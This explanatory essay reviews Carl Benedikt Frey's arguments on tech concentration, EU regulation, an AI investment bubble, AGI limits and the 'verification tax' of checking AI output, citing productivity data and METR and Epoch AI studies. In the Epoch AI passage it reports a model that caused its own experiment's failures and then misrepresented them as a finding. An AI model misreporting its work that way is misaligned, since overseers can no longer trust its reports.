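In the article, Frey also addressed the main economic objection to his view of concentration, that large firms dominate because some industries are cheaper to run at scale. In that case, the economies of scale that keep out small rivals also benefit customers. He replied by citing the economists Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who attribute the American trend more to lobbying for favourable rules than to unavoidable economies of scale.

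Frey wrote that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70 percent of the commercial market for language models and that Nvidia supplied about 92 percent of the specialized chips used to train them. The language-model market has since become more competitive. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies, though larger technology firms own stakes in both.

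Although Frey gives great importance to the break-up of AT&T, he does not expect much from breaking up today's large technology companies. He told Info-Tech Research Group that strong antitrust action against Meta or Google would probably just replace one social media platform with another. He would rather deter companies from buying their future rivals. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all listed on the stock market and stayed independent, whereas Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube sold to larger firms. To help more start-ups stay independent, he made two modest proposals: that regulators consider a start-up's valuation when reviewing a merger, because its turnover may still be tiny, and that governments make it cheaper to run a listed company.

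Foreign competition also matters to his argument. In *Want to destroy American business?*, a May 2025 essay for *The Economist*, Frey (2025) warned that tariffs choke growth in the long run. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, he said in a Project Syndicate column the same week that President Trump was dismantling the openness, impartial rules and competition on which American innovation depends.

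### Europe's rules and its divided market

Frey sees a different mix of barriers in Europe. His usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Companies of every size have to pay to comply with it. At Davos he said that large technology firms had made up the cost by taking a bigger share of the market, while young companies suffered. In earlier research, he and his colleagues estimated that the law had cut technology companies' profits by about 2.1 percent, with smaller firms hit hardest. He wants some regulation of AI, but he warned that regulating it like medicines would leave only a few companies able to compete and make governments dependent on them.

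The other barrier is the size of the market. Frey cited an IMF estimate that obstacles to trade in services between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 110 percent. A European start-up therefore has fewer customers within easy reach than an American or Chinese one, and less reason to invest in a good idea. He wants the EU to harmonize its rules for services and to ease the rules that burden small firms most, such as the GDPR.

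Economists usually infer figures like the 110 percent one by comparing how much countries trade with each other and how much they trade at home, so the result includes the effects of language and habit as well as law. Common rules would not remove the language barrier, although Frey has argued that machine translation might.

Others doubt both parts of the remedy. Tordoir, Guttenberg and Redeker (2026), in *Europe is chasing the wrong fix for its growth crisis*, criticized the consensus among European governments that too much regulation is to blame and that cutting it will restore growth. Their criticism counts against Frey's complaint about the GDPR more than against his argument about market size. ITIF's *Europe's Competitiveness Crisis Requires More Than Technocratic Tinkering* (2026) criticized the single-market plan as unrealistic. European countries had been working on it since at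 least 1951, and ITIF wanted them either to impose it now or to move on to things they could do. Frey told his Davos interviewer that Europe was slowly realizing it had to act, but that does little to show the plan is realistic.

### Weak growth and zero-sum politics

Frey argues that in an economy that does not grow, one person can get richer only if somebody else gets poorer. At Davos he said that people then come to see any gain by others as their own loss, and that this produces "very contentious and polarised politics". He expects this to get worse if AI does not raise growth. He argued that heavy spending on data centres is already pushing up interest rates, so indebted governments could end up with less money for public services and no extra growth to make up for it.

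He drew on two precedents to estimate how long a correction might take. In Britain, the gains from the factory system took around seven decades to reach most of the population. Most people could not vote, so they "voted with sticks and stones". The United States did better in the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of monopolies and political corruption. Public anger led to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced examinations for government jobs, and the Sherman Antitrust Act followed in 1890. Frey argues that a country needs capable officials before it can take on powerful companies. He told Info-Tech that the Trump administration was doing the reverse by cutting the civil service without first simplifying the rules it has to enforce.

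Both precedents are about sharing the gains from growth. The British and American economies were expanding, the American one quickly, but politics was still bitter. The precedents support Frey's view that democracies can correct course over several decades more than they support his claim that weak growth is what turns people against each other.

### Two op-eds on an AI bubble

In late 2025, Frey published two op-eds about a possible AI bubble within about two weeks. The first, *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (Frey, 2025), written for Project Syndicate in November, warned that the AI boom compared unfavourably with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Investors lost heavily in the dot-com crash, but the fibre-optic cable laid during the boom still carries traffic. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so companies have to keep buying new ones. The earlier boom also came with faster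 productivity growth, about 2.8 percent a year in the United States from 1995 to 2004. American productivity growth rose again to around 2.7 percent in 2024, but Frey thought it too soon to credit AI.

Frey's greatest concern was debt. The dot-com crash mostly hurt shareholders, whereas AI companies increasingly pay for data centres with bonds, leases and private loans that expose banks and insurers to losses. If revenue disappointed, he expected trouble to appear in credit markets before the stock market. The American government also had less room to help in a downturn, because its budget surplus of the late 1990s had become a deficit of nearly 6 percent of GDP by 2025.

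The second op-ed, for the *New York Times* in December, was much more cheerful. The Oxford Internet Institute lists it as "A Bursting Bubble Would Be Great for A.I.", and the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *Course correction*. Frey argued that scarcity pushes people to invent. After the Mississippi flood of 1927 drove farm workers away, landlords in the flooded counties bought tractors sooner than their neighbours did. In the same way, he wrote, companies short of money would have to build AI that needs fewer chips and less power. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already done this when American export controls limited its access to chips.

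The two pieces agree that companies are spending too much on hardware that will not last. They differ on what a crash would do because the November piece is about the economy and the December one is about AI research. But the same crash would affect both, and the December piece leaves out the banks and insurers discussed in November. It is also hard to reconcile with his views on concentration, because when credit is scarce, a start-up that depends on outside money is likely to fail before Google does.

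The flood is also an imperfect comparison. Landlords were short of workers but could still buy tractors, whereas a financial crash would leave AI companies short of money for both researchers and chips. Another of Frey's examples points the opposite way. He wrote that electric cars lost out after 1900 partly because of underinvestment in the power grid.

He also credited the GDPR, Europe's 2018 data rules, with pushing companies to refine existing models and train on artificial data. Seven weeks later at Davos, he called it a burden on small firms. A law can do both, but anyone deciding whether to loosen it would need to know which effect is larger. His prediction that scaling alone would bring no progress beyond the technology of 2025 has turned out to be wrong. AI became much more capable, and cheaper to use, while money was still plentiful.

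A fall in technology shares in autumn 2026 partly tested the two op-eds. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and about returns on AI spending, two concerns Frey had raised a year earlier. The most visible damage was to share prices, whereas Frey had expected it to be to lenders. It was also far smaller than in the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value. It is too early to tell whether tighter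 money will produce the leaner AI he hoped for.

A deeper fall could also hurt workers, whom the December op-ed barely mentions. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) drew on research showing that companies often automate faster during recessions. If a crash caused a recession, people could lose jobs to the downturn and to AI at the same time, when few new firms were hiring. Frey's public message after the sell-off was about productivity. In an interview MoneyWeek published on 22 November, under the headline "Don't expect AI to work miracles", he explained why new technology does not necessarily raise productivity.

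## Checking AI's work and the limits of AGI, in 2026

In spring 2026 Frey wrote two columns for Project Syndicate, which supplies articles to newspapers in many countries. In March he argued that people would still matter even if companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to perform any cognitive task. In April he argued that office workers who use today's AI spend much of the time it saves checking its output.

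### The "last invention"

The mathematician I.J. Good suggested in the mid-1960s that a machine more intelligent than people could design an even better machine, which could do the same in turn, so the first such machine would be the last thing people ever needed to invent. Frey disputed this in his March column, which ran in the Taipei Times on 24 March and in Arab News as *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* He accepted for the sake of argument that future AI could learn, run experiments and find new solutions, but still thought Good's conclusion did not follow.

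One of his reasons is that discovery depends on a series of steps, and the weakest step limits the whole process. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a small rubber seal failed in the cold, although there was nothing wrong with the shuttle's engines or software. Similarly, AGI might speed up the search for a drug, but someone would still have to run the clinical trials, win approval and manufacture the drug. Frey expects people to move to whichever steps AI cannot do.

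This is persuasive for medicines but less so for Good's own case of machines that design better machines, because an AI company can build and test a new model without a clinical trial. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders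 cannot fully check the estimate. A doubling is far less than the explosion Good imagined, but most of it probably came from the feedback he described.

Frey also argued that AGI would have to do better than people who use AGI, which is harder than doing better than people alone. He expects AI and people to have different blind spots, so that together they catch errors either would miss alone. His example is the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into positions that had not come up in their training.

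The example shows that a very strong program can have a hidden weakness, which is a good reason to test AI before relying on it. It does not show that people and AI work better together, because the amateur was playing against the program. The researchers had used another program to find the weakness, so machines can also help find blind spots. A person adds to the team only by knowing when to overrule the AI, and overruling it at the wrong moments makes the result worse.

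Finally, Frey argued that much of the knowledge that invention depends on has never been written down. Henry Ford's great achievement was how he organized production of the Model T, and delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited his factories because no blueprint contained what they needed. Rivals found Toyota's production system hard to copy for the same reason. Frey doubted that companies could record the missing knowledge by putting cameras and microphones everywhere, because workers might not share what they know and European privacy and AI law would get in the way.

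But the delegations did learn from Ford, and the unwritten knowledge did spread, though slowly. In his Davos interview with the World Economic Forum two months earlier, Frey himself had said that America exported mass production to the world. He had also granted that an AI can run experiments, and such an AI could acquire some unwritten knowledge by trial and error if someone gave it a factory to work in. His three arguments make a good case that AGI would take years to change some industries, but a weaker one that people will always be, as he put it, "the world's most decisive bottlenecks".

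### The verification tax

Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) reprints the April column. Frey was answering "Something Big Is Happening", a viral essay by the start-up founder Matt Shumer, and began with the economic data. American output per hour grew at an annualized rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. But a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder, grew only 0.2 percent over the year. In the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, the rate was about 3 percent.

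The difference between 1.8 and 0.2 percent is less informative than it appears because one figure covers a quarter and the other a year. If Frey used the San Francisco Fed's best-known series of this kind, the figures also measure different things. That series tracks total factor productivity, which excludes gains from giving workers more equipment and so usually grows more slowly than output per hour. Five months earlier, Frey had put American productivity growth at around 2.7 percent for 2024. The data fit his view that no boom had begun, but they fluctuate too much to establish why.

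Frey's explanation was what he called the verification tax, the time and expertise people spend checking AI output before anyone can rely on it. Earlier computers mostly helped people find, store and send information, and a spreadsheet did not make up its own arithmetic. Generative AI produces the report or the code itself, and its mistakes can look convincing. Anyone accountable for the result has to check it, which often requires the knowledge that the AI was supposed to replace. As a sum,

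$$G = (T_0 - T_d) - T_c$$

where $T_0$ is the time the work takes by hand, $T_d$ is the time it takes to get a draft from the AI, $T_c$ is the time spent checking and correcting the draft, and $G$ is the net gain.

In an invented example, a lawyer needs ten hours to write a court motion without AI. With AI, the draft takes one hour. If checking it takes four hours, the lawyer saves five hours overall. But if the draft relies on unfamiliar cases, and the lawyer has to read them all and rebuild the argument, checking might take eleven hours, so using AI would add two hours to the work.

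A lawyer who expected checking an AI draft to take longer than writing the motion would write it without AI. Losses therefore depend on people misjudging how long the checking will take, though they may also skip it. In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing made-up citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court, and the opposing lawyers caught the errors. Frey expects such mistakes to do more harm as companies use AI agents, which act on their own and can move money or delete a database before anyone notices.

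Frey's calculation leaves out the checking that human work already needs. A partner at a law firm also reads a junior's draft, so only the extra checking that AI requires should count. The amount of checking worth doing also changes over time, falling as AI makes fewer errors and rising as each error does more damage.

### How much faster AI makes people

Frey cited two studies to show that AI's effect depends on the task. In one, a large field study of customer support, agents given an AI assistant resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour. New workers gained much more than that, and the most experienced gained little. Frey attributed the gains to the problems being standardized, which made the assistant's suggestions easy to judge, and to the assistant quickly passing on good practice.

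The other study was METR's randomized trial of experienced open-source developers in early 2025. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Fortune reported that the developers expected AI to make them faster. Instead, tasks took about 19 percent longer with AI, which Frey attributed largely to time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

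Both studies timed the whole job, so their figures include time spent checking the AI's work. The figures do not show how large the verification tax was, because they also include time spent prompting and waiting. The workers differed too, since developers who already know their code well have less to learn from an AI than a new support agent does.

The developer result was also out of date when Frey used it. Two months before his column, METR (2026) published early results from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

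| METR's developer trials | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer results are consistent with no effect, but METR thought they probably understated AI's benefit, because the people and tasks that benefit most were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that more recent models materially speed developers up. Frey's column mentioned none of this, although these findings remove his only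 experimental evidence that checking AI's work can cancel its whole benefit.

Nobody has measured the size of the speed-up well. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR suspects that people use AI for extra, less important tasks, such as building unnecessary dashboards. The answers may also be unreliable, because developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. People who misjudge their savings this badly could well incur the losses in Frey's calculation without noticing.

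Epoch AI, a research group, examined finished code by 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had language models estimate how long each piece would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

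### Scaling and real work

At Davos in January 2026, Frey had also said that the era of scaling, in which companies improved AI by adding data and computing power to existing methods, was ending. He cited the Go result there too, as evidence that AI performs badly in unfamiliar situations. He thought progress would require new research, and that future AI might rely on small language models, symbolic AI (which follows explicit rules), or some combination.

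METR's time horizons are one way to test this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Frey spoke, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, which Anthropic released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still fast and had become harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the horizon had doubled about every four months. An updated version with much longer tasks showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI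 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Others have checked the time horizon method. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Early jumps in the time horizon were therefore easier to achieve than they looked, but this does not explain the recent growth, which is in much longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

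Time horizons do not show whether progress came from more computing power or better methods, so Frey may have been right that new ideas would matter more. But progress did not pause while researchers looked for a new approach, and the leading systems are still large language models.

His argument about checking holds up better. A horizon of 12 hours means that AI fails half of the tasks of that length, and someone has to find out which half. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, the AI succeeds with probability $p$, checking takes $c$ hours and a failed attempt is worthless. Ignoring the time spent on prompting, using AI takes $c + (1-p)T$ hours on average, which is less than $T$ only if

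$$c < pT$$

If AI is right half the time, using it saves time as long as checking its work takes less than half as long as doing the work. This condition is easy to meet when a program can test the result automatically, but much harder when the only way to check an analysis is to repeat most of it.

METR mostly uses tasks that a program can check, and AI does worse on ordinary work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI ability,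 so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded them as it would an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment, which caused 22 percent of runs to give no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues point out that a task scored at 65 percent is still a failure, because a person must find and fix every mistake.

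Epoch AI later tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This is close to what Frey described in April, but it may not last. Epoch AI had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because AI usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Once AI is reliable enough at a task, most of the checking can stop and the saving increases sharply.

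### Mathematics and other work that is cheap to check

AI's solutions to long-standing mathematical problems fit Frey's account well, even though they might seem to contradict a forecast of disappointing results. Finding a proof can take years, so $T_0$ in the sum is very large. $T_c$ is small because a computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes it in a formal language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is usually a small job.

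AI also improves more readily at work that is easy to check. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. According to Newsroom America, this is one reason for the large gains in mathematics and coding. It is harder to train a model to choose a good research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was right. So AI tends to be strongest in work where the verification tax is lowest, a connection Frey did not make.

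Mathematics is a poor guide to the rest of the economy for the same reason. A proof is finished once someone has verified it, whereas a new drug still has to go through the rest of the chain that Frey described in his March column. Software is somewhere in between, because automatic tests catch many errors but don't show whether a program is what the customer wanted. Frey's prediction of weak productivity growth therefore depends on how much work is like a legal brief and how much is like a proof, which he did not estimate.

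### Who will do the checking

Frey cites evidence that novices gain most from AI, but he also argues that checking AI's work takes an expert. Both can be true of different jobs. A new support agent can see whether a suggested answer solves a customer's problem, but a new lawyer may not recognize that a cited case does not exist or does not support the argument.

This limits his comparison of AI with satellite navigation, which he had repeated at Davos three months earlier. Satellite navigation let newcomers compete with experienced drivers at once because a driver quickly finds out if the directions are wrong. A client cannot judge a tax return so easily. If AI lets an accountant in Manila prepare American accounts, someone who knows American tax law must still take responsibility for them, and that may be an accountant in New York. Where checking is difficult, AI could make experts more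 valuable, even though satellite navigation reduced the value of taxi drivers' experience.

Frey warned that companies may also run short of experts. If they use AI for first drafts and hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, fewer people will learn enough to check the drafts later. These companies look more efficient until a hidden error becomes public. Employment of young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI has already fallen behind, though researchers have not established that AI is the cause. The incentives also support his warning, because a company pays the whole cost of training a junior and may then lose that employee to a competitor.

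The shortage would matter less if AI could do the checking, but so far it can't reliably assess work that requires judgement. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. But METR also found that AI's attempts to design new tests had improved within a year from clearly below METR's standard to borderline acceptable, and a junior hired in 2026 will take much longer than a year to become an expert.

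To make AI's work easier to check, Frey wanted AI systems to show where their claims come from and keep audit trails, which are records of what an agent did and when. He also wanted clear standards for how carefully people must check. His example was a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. An audit trail reduces checking time because the reviewer does not have to reconstruct what happened. The judge's rule prevents errors by making lawyers spend time checking, so it does not save them any. Frey expects courts, insurers and professional bodies to take much longer to work out such arrangements than companies take to release new models.

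Frey's interview with Matthew Partridge of MoneyWeek appeared two days after METR's November report on time horizons. In the interview, Frey said that new technology need not boost productivity. METR's figures do not contradict this, because they measure what AI can do, not how much more companies produce with it.
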